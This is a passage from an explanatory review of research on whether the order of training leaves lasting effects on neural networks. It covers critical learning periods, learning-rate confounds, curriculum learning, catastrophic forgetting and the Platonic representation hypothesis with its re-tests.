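The mark lasts because any two pathway strengths that add up to 1 give the right output for every input, so nothing in the training favours an even split. Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all weights, wouldn't restore the balance here either, because it shrinks both pathways by the same percentage. The imbalance would matter if something later damaged pathway 1. The evenly split network would keep half its output, while the unbalanced one would keep about 1 percent.

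Competition between the pathways is stronger when they have more layers. With D layers in each pathway, growth is proportional to s raised to the power 2 − 2/D. With one layer the exponent is zero, so both pathways gain the same amount however strong they are. The table shows the rule's results when pathway 1 starts at 0.02, pathway 2 starts at 0.01 and neither is ever blocked.

| Layers in each pathway | Pathway 1 ends at | Pathway 2 ends at |
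|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.876 | 0.124 |

Kleinman and colleagues compared pathways with 2 to 13 layers and found the same pattern, though a short early block had a larger effect in deeper networks. They also trained a larger network, with four layers of 100 units in each pathway, on a task with eight features of different strengths. When they blocked one pathway for the first 150 epochs, the other learned all eight features. An equally long block starting at epoch 400 affected only the four weakest features, which the network had not yet learned, and one starting at epoch 750 had almost no effect. So in this model, each feature has its own critical period, which ends once the network has learned it.

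Another of their simulations shows that the block does not harm the pathway's ability to learn. They blocked one pathway for 200 epochs and permanently removed one feature from the other. Once the blocked pathway opened, it learned the missing feature and nothing else. They modelled the simulation on a 1972 animal experiment in which the neuroscientist R. W. Guillery covered one eye and damaged a small area of the other. The covered eye later took over only the part of vision that the damaged area would have served.

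### How much data removes the mark

In the two-pathway model, the network always ends up giving correct answers. To find out when early training also damages the answers, Kleinman and colleagues studied matrix completion, the problem of filling in the missing cells of a table. For example, if a few underlying tastes explain everyone's film ratings, a program can predict how a viewer would rate a film they haven't seen. The number of underlying patterns, here tastes, is the table's rank.

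The networks first trained on a 100-by-100 table of rank 10 and then, for 30,000 epochs, on a different table of rank 5. Training used 2,000 of the 10,000 cells. A three-layer network still learned the rank-5 table well if the first stage lasted up to about 10,000 epochs. After a longer first stage, it settled on a table of rank higher than 5, which fitted the visible cells but made larger errors on the hidden ones. However, networks that began with a table of rank 2 later learned the rank-5 table as well as if they had started with it.

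With 3,000 or 4,000 visible cells, the first stage no longer made any difference. Many complicated tables match 2,000 cells as well as the correct simple one does, so the network can stay near the solution it already has. More cells rule those alternatives out. In practice, a lasting mark therefore depends on whether real training data fit as many different solutions as the 2,000 cells did.

### Blurred images

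Image networks with the usual non-linear functions lose accuracy when their early training images are poor. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained a network to name the objects in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For the first N epochs, they blurred every image by shrinking it from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained the network on sharp images for another 160 epochs. A control network received only the 160 epochs of sharp images. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final network was much less accurate, with up to three times the control's error rate.

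In this design, a longer blur also means more blurred images, so the design confounds the timing of the blur with its amount. Achille and colleagues separated the two by blurring the images for 40 epochs in every run and varying when the blur began. Blur that began around epoch 30 did the most damage, while blur that began late did little or none. This is better evidence that timing matters.

Networks that first trained on upside-down images, or with the class labels swapped, quickly caught up with the control. Replacing the images with random noise did some damage, but less than blurring them. Achille and colleagues' explanation is that a network learns nothing about natural images from noise, but wrongly learns from blurred images that natural images contain no fine detail. Upside-down photographs still have sharp edges and textures, so a network that first trains on them can keep most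 of what its early layers learned.

To find out where the damage lay, the researchers used Fisher information to estimate how much the network's output depended on the weights in each layer. Fisher information is high when a small change to a weight would change the output a lot. In an undamaged network, the output depended most on the middle layers. In a network that saw blurred images for 100 epochs, it depended more on the top layers, and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped after the images became sharp. When the blur ended earlier, this dependence partly shifted between layers. The early blur therefore changed how much the network relied on each layer as well as its final score.

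Total Fisher information rose steeply early in training and fell later, even as accuracy kept improving. Its rise and fall closely tracked the network's sensitivity to blur. This correlation doesn't show that high Fisher information makes a network sensitive to blur.

Achille and colleagues point out that accuracy declined smoothly as the blur lasted longer. If early training simply sent the network towards either a good or a bad low point of the loss, some networks should escape completely and others stay trapped. The two-pathway model could explain the smooth decline, because its solutions form a continuous range and a longer block moves the network further along it.

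### The learning-rate objection

The main objection to the blur experiment is that the damaged network might have recovered with a higher learning rate. Achille and colleagues lowered the rate by 3 percent after each epoch. If the blur ended at epoch 100, the network started training on sharp images at less than 5 percent of the original rate, while the control network started at the full rate.

The falling learning rate also complicates the test with 40 epochs of blur. When the blur started at epoch 0, the rate was still at 30 percent of its initial value when the blur ended, which left more room for recovery than the 12 percent that remained after blur from epoch 30 to epoch 70. Blur late in training could do little damage because the learning steps were so small by then. The schedule alone could therefore make the damage peak partway through training.

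Achille and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the main experiment at a constant learning rate. They still found a critical period, though it lasted longer. But the constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in their ordinary runs. The control therefore rules out a falling learning rate as the only cause, but it doesn't rule out a low learning rate.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, first reproduced the effect of blur in a ResNet-18 network, also with 160 epochs of clean images at the end. He then reset the learning rate to its starting value of 0.1 when the blur ended, so that the network learned from the clean images in steps as large as a new network would take. The reset nearly closed the gap in accuracy. Higher restart rates led to better recovery. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs widened the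 gap, because the ordinary schedule would still have had the rate at about 0.054 or 0.030, respectively.

This weakens the claim that no amount of later training can repair the damage. At least in this network, most of the damage lasted only because later weight updates were too small. But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation, since networks that started on upside-down images recovered under the ordinary falling schedule. Small updates seem to be enough when the early layers need little change, and they seem to need more change after training on blurred images.

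Pawlak measured accuracy, so the repaired networks could still differ from undamaged ones in their representations. He also found that when he corrupted the images of only some classes during early training, the finished networks confused those classes with the ones whose images had always been clean, even when overall accuracy stayed high. Pawlak concludes that changing the learning rate does less to repair this kind of damage.

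His other tests confirm that the type of distortion matters. Under the falling schedule, moderate changes to brightness or colour saturation left no gap. Moderate blur lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, and moderate pixelation lowered it by more than 2.

### Warm-starting and loss of plasticity

An early stage of training can do harm even when its images are good. In warm-starting, a network trains on part of a dataset and then continues on all of it. An engineer might do this to save time when new data arrive, but Ash and Adams reported in 2020 that such networks end up less accurate than networks trained on all the data from the start.

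Pawlak reproduced the effect by training a network first on 1,000 images, 2 percent of the full set, and then on the full set for 160 epochs. Accuracy fell further than it had after blurring. The early images were undistorted and remained in the training set, so misleading content can't explain the loss. He attributes it to overfitting, in which the network fits the few early images so closely that it becomes worse at learning from others. Reinforcement-learning agents, which gather their own data, can similarly overfit to their first experiences.

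Early training can also have a lasting effect through loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. This differs from the competition between pathways. In the linear model, a blocked pathway could still learn whatever the other pathway had not learned, whereas a network that has lost plasticity learns less even though there is still something to learn. The length of an early stage in an agent's development could therefore matter as much as its content.

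Time spent training can't by itself explain the results with blurred images, because networks that trained on upside-down images for the same number of epochs did not show the same loss in performance. If training simply used up a network's ability to learn, both groups should have shown that loss.

The gap from warm-starting also had a simple remedy, since it disappeared when Pawlak reset the learning rate at the start of the second stage. The lower accuracy therefore depended on how the second stage was run and was not a permanent result of starting on a small dataset. Anyone who uses warm-starting as evidence for lasting effects of order should include a learning-rate reset as a control.

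### Two sensors

The strongest evidence of a change in representations comes from networks with two inputs. In Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, one pathway received the left half of each CIFAR-10 image, the other received the right half, and later layers combined the two. The researchers blurred the right half for an initial period, then trained on sharp halves for 180 epochs. Both halves were equally informative on average, so any final preference for the left had to come from the early blur.

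They measured that preference separately for each unit in the last layer before the network's answer. To find out how much a unit depends on the left half, they held the right half fixed, tried many left halves and recorded the variance of the unit's activity. They then did the reverse, and combined the two variances:

relative source variance = (variance from left − variance from right) / (variance from left + variance from right)

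A unit that depends on both halves equally scores 0, and one that depends on only one half scores 1 or −1. If varying the left half gives a variance of 3 and varying the right half gives 1, the score is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1), or 0.5.

After normal training, most units depended about equally on both halves. When one half was blurred for long enough early in training, they depended almost entirely on the other, even though both halves had been sharp for the last 180 epochs. Accuracy also fell, but much less, because the network could classify most objects from one half.

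In another version, the two halves were unblurred but came from different photographs during the early stage, and the network had to name the object in one half, chosen at random. Each half was as informative as before. After a long early stage of this kind and then normal training, some units responded only to the left half and others only to the right. The researchers compare this to strabismus, a misalignment of the eyes that can permanently impair depth perception if doctors do not correct it early.

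The loss of accuracy was larger on a task that required combining the two inputs. The researchers trained a transformer, a different kind of network, to recognise human actions from two frames of the same video. The network could detect movement only by comparing the frames. When the frames came from unrelated videos during a sensitive early period, accuracy at the end of training was up to 20 percent lower.

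Mismatched frames early in training did little harm when the researchers changed the training objective. They first hid patches of both frames and trained the transformer to reconstruct them, which it could do partly by using one frame to fill in the other. They then trained it to name actions for 20 epochs. Reconstruction is a form of self-supervised learning, so the critical period in video may apply to networks trained on labels rather than to networks in general.

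A simpler linear model in the same work, with a single hidden layer shared by all its inputs, shows another limit. Removing one input initially stopped it from learning a useful feature of another, but it later recovered completely. The final data favoured one arrangement of this network, which training eventually reached, whereas every split of the work was equally good in the two-pathway linear network. The non-linear networks did not recover within the training they received. Pawlak's experiments had only one input, so they do not show whether resetting the learning rate would also restore units that depend on both halves.

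### Features learned first

The experiments so far all involve distorted, missing or mismatched experience. A developmental history might instead present good material in different orders. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied the effect of order in networks that learned two features of the same input and eventually computed both with high accuracy.

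In the basic experiment, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even. The network had a separate output for each feature, so the two played equal roles in the task. By the end of training, it got both right on lists it had not trained on.

The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the network's internal activity each feature explained. Suppose the easy feature moves the activity 3 units up or down along one direction, and the hard feature moves it 1 unit along another. The variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature explains 90 percent of the total.

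When the networks learned both features together, the easy one explained far more of the variance. Networks learn easy features sooner, so the gap could come from either order or difficulty. To separate the two, the researchers trained some networks on the hard feature until they had mastered it, then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained more. Teaching the easy feature first made little difference, since the networks would have learned it first anyway. The results are averages over ten seeds.

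The hard feature may seem weak partly because there are several ways to compute it. A network might represent combinations of the four entries without strongly representing whether their sum is odd or even. When the researchers counted every combination of those entries, the gap vanished in networks that had learned the hard feature first but remained large in networks that had learned both features together. Order therefore explains part of the gap, and the variety of possible encodings explains some of the rest. *Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up by Lampinen and colleagues, also concludes that learning order does not fully account for the difference, and notes that other researchers have seen similar biases in larger models.

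This is good evidence that two networks can do the same task equally well and still be organised differently because of what they learned first. However, the networks that learned the hard feature first also had extra training on it, so this isn't a perfect test of order alone.

The effect also depends on the type of network and how it is trained, so the feature learned first is not always the one represented most strongly. Among image networks that learned colour, texture and shape at the same time, one type represented colour most strongly, as expected, because colour is the easiest to learn. ResNets favoured shape, although they too learned it last. In the networks that classified lists, training with both the Adam optimizer and dropout, which randomly switches off units, gave the hard feature a slight advantage by the end.

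Lampinen and colleagues showed that shares of variance can matter even when the network outputs both features correctly. When they pushed the internal activity along the direction of one feature, the network's answer changed for that feature but not for the other. The hard feature needed a much smaller push, so it might be easier to disrupt by accident. A large difference in shares can also mislead researchers, because a plot of the two main directions of activity showed the easy feature clearly and almost nothing of the hard one.

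### The Picbreeder skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim about order. It compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole image. Researchers can also view each internal neuron's activity as an image, which shows how the network builds up the picture.

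One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents for the next set. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then changed the parents' networks at random, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Visitors kept whatever looked interesting, and over many generations a symmetrical pattern became a face-like shape and then a skull, which nobody had set out to draw.

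The other network had the same layers as a rearranged version of the Picbreeder network. Kumar and colleagues gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the finished skull, and the two images look identical.

In the Picbreeder network's internal images, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to parts such as the eyes and mouth. The copy's neurons show a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the copy usually distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation, and the opposite a unified factored representation. The copy's representation is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, such as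 drawing each side of the face, and entangled because changing one part disturbs others that should be independent.

The researchers checked whether the disorder might come from looking at neurons one at a time instead of in combination. The difference persisted when they examined the main directions of activity and when they changed the weights in random directions. It also appeared in copies built from more standard neurons.

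They attribute this to the order of learning. The Picbreeder network had symmetry before it had a face, so later details could build on that symmetry. The copy had to learn both sides of the skull at once and learned them separately, and merging them afterwards would be difficult. They suggest that a model trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time might similarly learn a separate, makeshift arithmetic for calculus.

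The comparison is not a matched control for order. The two networks have the same output and the same layers, but they differ in at least four other ways:

- NEAT changed one network by random mutation and selection, while gradient descent trained the other.
- The Picbreeder network started small and grew, while the copy had its full size from the start.
- People selected the Picbreeder images, and they may have favoured symmetry because they find it attractive.
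- The Picbreeder network's ancestors drew many other images along the way, while the copy trained on only one.

Any of these could have produced the tidier organisation. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that NEAT's role is not well understood. They cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which NEAT had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people guiding it. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that NEAT alone does not produce tidy networks, but the experiment removed both human selection and the sequence of earlier images, so it can't show which mattered.

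A direct test of whether order matters would train every network by gradient descent. One group would train on the skull's ancestors in their historical order, another would train on the same images in shuffled order, and both would then train on the skull itself. If only the first group represented symmetry in one place, the order of training would be the likely cause.

Two of the same researchers, Lehman and Stanley (2026), later examined the effects of this difference in organisation in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They repeatedly trained networks to change part of a picture and then change it back, for instance by gradually opening and closing the skull's mouth. Training covered only the region being changed. After 30 cycles, the Picbreeder networks still drew the rest of the picture well, while networks trained by gradient descent from random weights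 had corrupted it. When the change was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, all the networks forgot a great deal.

They also trained new networks by gradient descent with an added objective of matching the distances between inputs in the Picbreeder network's internal activity. These networks forgot less than ordinary copies but more than the originals. The advantage therefore seems to lie at least partly in the representation, and gradient descent can produce some of it with the right objective. But the new networks imitated a finished network and didn't go through its history, so the result doesn't show that the order of experience created the advantage.

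A smaller experiment tests staging more directly. Lehman and Stanley built a network by hand to compute the absolute value of x, with the symmetry between positive and negative numbers built in. They then trained it, on positive numbers only, to lower the slope from 1 to 0.25 and raise it again. Changing the slope in a single jump damaged the network's answers for negative numbers, but five or more small steps did little damage because the changes stayed compatible with the built-in symmetry. Networks that had learned the same function from examples forgot just as badly with small steps as with a single jump, so a gradual sequence helped only the network whose representation was already well organised.

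## The view that order fades and data and objective decide

Most of the lasting effects in the previous section depended on a loss with many equally good solutions. When a loss has only one best solution, identical further training removes the difference between two networks at a rate that is easy to calculate.

### A problem with one best solution

Suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is ½ × c × (w − m)². The loss is lowest at w = m, and the curvature c sets how steeply it rises on either side. The gradient is c × (w − m), so each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight's distance from m by (1 − learning rate × c).

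Now take two copies of the model with different histories, one with a weight of 4 and the other with a weight of 0, and give them the same further training. Both distances from m shrink by the same factor, so the gap between the copies does too:

new gap = (1 − learning rate × curvature) × old gap

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.5, the factor is 0.95. After 100 steps, the gap has shrunk from 4 to 0.024, about 0.6 percent of its original size. The data and the loss function determine m, and the early history cannot change it.

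In a model with many weights, each direction has its own curvature and its own factor. If the curvature is 0.001, the factor is 0.9999, and 99 percent of the gap is left after 100 steps and 37 percent after 10,000. The amount of training that is enough can therefore differ greatly between features of the same network.

Those who believe that order leaves lasting marks can point out that, even in this simple case, the gap closes only if the learning rate stays high. If the rate starts at 0.1 and falls by 3 percent after every step, the gap levels off at about 18 percent of its original size because the steps become too small to close it. Pawlak's experiments with blurred images suggest that much of the damage there lasted for the same reason.

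### What survives in a deep network

The calculation assumes that the loss curves upwards everywhere and in every direction. In deep networks, some directions are flat. Along these, the factor is exactly 1, so the gap never shrinks. The two-pathway network had a flat direction because any split of the work between its pathways gave the right output. In other places the loss curves downwards, as on a ridge between two valleys. With a curvature of −0.5, the factor is 1.05, so a gap of 0.01 grows to about 1.3 in 100 steps, and the two networks may end up in different valleys.

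If two networks are in the same valley, the argument still applies to any difference between them that affects the training loss. The effects of order should therefore fade from a network's answers on familiar material sooner than from its internal organisation, because the loss only partly determines that organisation.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, worked out exactly how one such opening behaves in a linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an internal layer. The smallest version has one weight e into the internal layer and one weight w out of it, so a perfect copy needs e × w = 1. Setting both weights to 1 achieves this. Setting e = 2 and w = 0.5 does too, but doubles the internal activity.

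With very small steps, gradient descent leaves e² − w² unchanged. A network that starts with a value of 0 ends with weights of 1 and 1, and one that starts with a value of 3.75 ends with weights of 2 and 0.5. In larger autoencoders, the starting weights can stretch some internal features more than others, which keeps the CKA between two runs below 1 no matter how much data they receive. Weight decay removes this effect because it penalises large weights, and the penalty is smallest when the weights in and out are equal.

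This result contradicts the strongest form of the view, that data and objective decide everything. But it doesn't show that early experience matters, because in the two-weight version e² − w² stays the same whatever data the network is trained on, so the trace comes from the random starting weights. Practical training takes larger steps, which change this quantity. Shi and colleagues also report that ordinary trained networks contradicted several of the theory's predictions.

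### When a curriculum changes the end point

In *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021) worked out when a curriculum changes only the speed of learning and when it also changes the result. In their model, a one-layer student network learns to give the same yes-or-no answers as a one-layer teacher network with fixed weights. In most of the analysis, half the teacher's weights are zero, so half the inputs are irrelevant and the student must learn to ignore them. The irrelevant inputs are all zero in easy examples and vary as much as the relevant ones in hard examples.

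If the student sees each example only once, putting the easy examples first speeds up learning but has little effect on its final accuracy. With the best settings for each order, easy-first usually did best, but only by a modest margin. When the student started with large weights, hard-first could do best. Saglietti and colleagues suggest that differences in settings such as the size of the starting weights might explain why earlier studies disagreed about which order to use.

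If the student can revisit its examples until it stops improving, the curriculum has no benefit. The loss is convex (bowl-shaped, as in the one-weight example), and each set of examples has one best solution. A student that finishes the easy examples and then trains fully on the hard ones therefore reaches the same solution as one that saw only the hard ones.

To give the early stage a lasting influence, the researchers added a penalty to the later stage's loss:

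new loss = loss on the later examples + ½ × γ × (distance from the weights at the end of the earlier stage)²

The number γ sets the strength of this coupling. Suppose two copies of a one-weight model finish early training with weights of 4 and 0, then train on the same final stage, where the best weight is 2. Both end at 2 without coupling, but if the coupling is a quarter as strong as the curvature of the final loss, they end at 2.4 and 1.6, and more training doesn't bring them closer.

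With coupling, the curriculum improved final accuracy in the full model, and easy-first nearly always beat hard-first. The benefit was large when only a small share of the inputs was relevant, because easy examples help the student learn which inputs to ignore. When more than half were relevant, splitting the data into stages could do harm. The researchers also tested coupling on pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs, where a one-layer network had to name the object on the left and ignore a distractor on the right. They created easy examples by lowering the distractor's contrast. The curriculum improved accuracy, particularly when much of the data was easy.

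This theory supports the view that order fades, because the early stage affected the fully trained student only when the researchers wrote it into the objective. Those who think order leaves lasting marks can answer that a deep network's loss isn't convex, so the network may keep a trace of its early training even without coupling. Saglietti and colleagues accept this possibility, but saw no clear sign of such memory in the curriculum experiments available at the time. Kleinman and colleagues later found lasting effects in deep networks without coupling, though mostly from blocked or mismatched inputs rather than an easy-to-hard order.

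### Hundreds of orderings

Wu and colleagues tried 180 ways of growing the training set, combining five starting fractions, six growth periods and six shapes of growth curve. They paired each with easy-first, hard-first and random orders, and ran the resulting 540 strategies on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They rated a photograph as easy if networks trained without it usually classified it correctly. Across all their experiments, they trained more than 25,000 networks.

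None of these strategies significantly beat ordinary training (see the section on experiments). Each run lasted 35,200 updates, or about 100 passes through the data, and the three orders reached about the same accuracy.

The result for easy-first training is weaker evidence than it looks. Across 142 combinations of network and training method, Wu and colleagues found that similar networks learn photographs in a similar order even when the data are shuffled. Putting the easy photographs first barely changed that order, so easy-first training may have had very little effect on how the networks learned. The hard-first result is stronger evidence because that training did make networks learn difficult photographs sooner, and they still ended with about the same accuracy.

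Order did matter when training was short. There was still no benefit with 17,600 updates, but easy-first training beat ordinary training with 1,760 or 352. Hard-first training did not beat ordinary training in these shorter runs. This fits the shrinking-gap calculation, in which differences between histories are largest when training stops early. At 352 updates, gradually adding photographs in random order also helped, so part of the easy-first gain came from starting with fewer photographs.

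Easy-first training also helped when the researchers scrambled 20 to 80 percent of the labels in CIFAR-100. But mislabeled photographs count as difficult, and the best schedules at 20 and 60 percent noise never used them. That gain came from leaving out bad data, so it is weak evidence that order matters. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs of food. Curricula gave no benefit in full-length training on 75,000 images, but they helped in short runs and on a larger set with noisy labels, which the researchers tested with a single seed.

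In *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, Hacohen and Weinshall (2019) used the same three orders and kept the classes balanced as the training set grew. Wu and colleagues cite these experiments among those in which hard-first training did worse than the alternatives, so published results do not all show that direction is irrelevant.

Someone who expects order to have lasting effects can also object to the design of the experiments. Most of the schedules ended with a long period of training on the full set, which gave any early difference time to fade, and no photograph left the training set once it had entered. Wu and colleagues also measured accuracy, not representations, so they could have missed the kind of effect that Lampinen and colleagues found. Lampinen and colleagues' networks got both features right whichever they learned first, but the order affected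 how strongly they represented each one.

### Forgetting is a different reason

Later training can also overwrite what a network learned earlier. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the gradient is computed only from the current data. If those data don't include an earlier task, the loss doesn't penalize changes that ruin the network's answers on that task.

For example, a small network has two weights, w₁ and w₂. It multiplies each weight by its own input and adds the results. Task A has inputs (1, 1) and a correct answer of 2. Task B has inputs (1, 0) and a correct answer of 0. The weights start at zero.

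| Training | Final weights | Answer on A (should be 2) | Answer on B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B only | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A, then B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| A and B together | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

Training on A moves both weights to 1. Training on B then returns the first weight to zero, because B uses it, and the answer on A falls from 2 to 1. If the network then trains on both tasks together, it reaches (0, 2) from any of these starting points, since only those weights solve both.

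The example shows two ways early training can lose its influence. After the mixed final phase, the network can do both tasks, and the order of earlier training no longer matters because every order leads to the same solution. With forgetting, the network can no longer do the early task properly, so order still matters a great deal, but only through what came last. Researchers can tell the two apart by testing the network on the early task.

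Forgetting is also consistent with the opposing view, because a low score on an early task doesn't prove that the early experience no longer affects the network. The network that trained on A and then B has a second weight of 1, while the one that trained only on B has a second weight of 0. Both answer B perfectly, so a test on B would not reveal the difference. Further training on B would never erase this trace of A, because B doesn't use the second weight.

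### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If order fades, networks with very different histories should end up with similar representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening, even between networks trained on different kinds of data. They propose that as models become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Pictures and text are the shadows here.

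The researchers measured similarity by mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. They gave a set of images to a vision model and the images' captions to a language model. For each image, they found the ten other images closest to it in the vision model's representations, and the ten other captions closest to its caption in the language model's. If two of those ten images have their captions among the ten captions, the pair scores 0.2. The overall score is the average over all pairs, and two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on a set of 1,024 pairs.

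Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different designs, objectives and training data. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. The researchers then compared vision models with language models on Wikipedia images and captions, and found that better language models agreed more with vision models.

They suggest several causes. Fewer representations suit a model that must do more tasks, and a larger model is more likely to find the best of them. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which would narrow the range further. None of these causes depends on the order of training.

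Their mathematical argument concerns a learner that judges whether two observations occurred close together in time. At the optimum, the similarity of its representations of a and b equals their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant:

similarity of a and b = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability of observing a and b within a short window. If each appears 10 percent of the time, they would appear together 1 percent of the time by chance. If they appear together 5 percent of the time, their similarity is log 5, or about 1.6. When pictures and words are both complete, one-to-one records of the same events, these probabilities are the same in each, so a learner given the pictures and a learner given the words arrive at the same similarities.

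The formula appeals to people who think that order fades because it contains no training history. But it describes an optimum and does not show that every training run reaches it. It also depends on the probabilities of things occurring together within each window, which would barely change if a child's days were rearranged but would change completely if the individual moments were shuffled.

Huh and colleagues also cite evidence that the weights of networks with the same design often end in the same low-loss region once researchers line up matching neurons. This would make the one-bowl calculation more relevant to deep networks than their many low points suggest. The other side replies that such a region can still contain flat directions, along which early differences persist.

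The highest agreement they measured between vision and language models was only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

### The re-tests

Critics have since found problems with both the measurements and the interpretation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity measures rise with model size even when two representations have nothing in common. One reason is the bias described earlier, which gives wide models a high CKA when there are few test items. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, and because researchers usually report the best-matching pair, extra layers make a high score by chance more likely.

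Their correction is to shuffle the pairing between images and captions many times and repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. The high end of these shuffled scores becomes the new zero:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

The correction changes an observed score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.2 to 0.25, and sets any score below the threshold to 0. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, it reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

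Shared neighbours may be weaker evidence that two models are similar than they seem. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that with only 1,024 images to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. Both might match a photograph of a car with any other car. With millions of images, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

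When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the comparison set from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that handled the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. Overlap between vision and language stayed steady only when the number of neighbours compared grew with the set, to 1 percent of all items. The models therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the rising trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

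*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the distinction between relations and distances matters more than the one between local and global structure. The researchers linked the items in each model's representation into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of connections that joins every item, and counted the connections that two models shared. Better models shared more connections, so agreement extended beyond close neighbours, but it weakened when the connections also had to be similar in length.

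Shi and colleagues tried to reconcile these results. They found that about 88 percent of the shared tree connections join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the neighbour measure. They also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can reverse a trend, because it subtracts a chance level that grows with the model. In one family of language models, it changed a trend of 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers with the original preparation of the data, the corrected CKA trend kept its direction, so they consider global convergence an open question.

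Their theory also gives the objective a clear role. In an idealised model, two learners with different contrastive objectives (training goals that pull related items together and push others apart) ranked all the distances identically but gave them different sizes, so neighbour overlap would be perfect while CKA would stay below 1. Giving both learners the same objective would close that gap, but more data would not.

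Other work questions what the similarity means. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, so part of the resemblance comes from shared design rather than learning. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between similarity and performance appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't distinguish a representation of the world from a spurious correlation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation, partly because a probability distribution over events isn't a representation and so can't be what the models converge on.

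### Why similar models do not show that order is irrelevant

Even if the hypothesis were correct, it wouldn't settle whether order matters, because none of these comparisons deliberately varied the order of training while keeping the data fixed. If most of the models were trained on shuffled data, that could be why they resemble one another, and a model trained in stages might still turn out different.

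Similarity scores can also be high even when order has an effect. In the invented example from the section on experiments, the average CKA was high both within and across groups, and the effect showed only in the small gap between the two averages. Comparing models that differ in data, size and design at once can't isolate a gap that small.

Supporters of the fading view can reasonably argue that if different data, objectives and designs lead to similar representations, changing only the order should matter even less. This argument would be good if the similarity were nearly complete, but order could still affect finer details when networks agree only on broad categories. The Picbreeder comparison also suggests that networks can produce the same output with very different internal organisation.

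The low scores are also weak evidence for the opposing view. Vision and language models may disagree because a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Models that handle the same kind of data agree much more, but even there a score of 0.5 could be due entirely to differences in design, objective or random starting weights, rather than order.

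## The view that the human sequence is a good curriculum

What a baby sees changes as its body develops. At two to four months, infants have little control over their posture, so the same face or stretch of ceiling can stay in view for a long time. At six to eight months they are learning to sit, crawl and use objects, and by ten to twelve months they are beginning to walk. What they see becomes more varied and changes faster. Those who consider the human sequence a good curriculum think that the slow, simple input of the first months makes later learning easier, and that machines would benefit from the same order.

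There is separate evidence that children's experience is good training material, whatever its order. Sheybani and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which toddlers and adults wore cameras in the same setting. A network fine-tuned on the toddlers' images became better at classifying objects than one fine-tuned on the adults' images, possibly because toddlers hold things close, so objects fill more of the picture. Other networks trained only on children's head-camera video reached up to 70 percent of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But their training data pooled video from children aged 6 to 32 months, so the results can't show whether order mattered.

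### Infants' head-camera video

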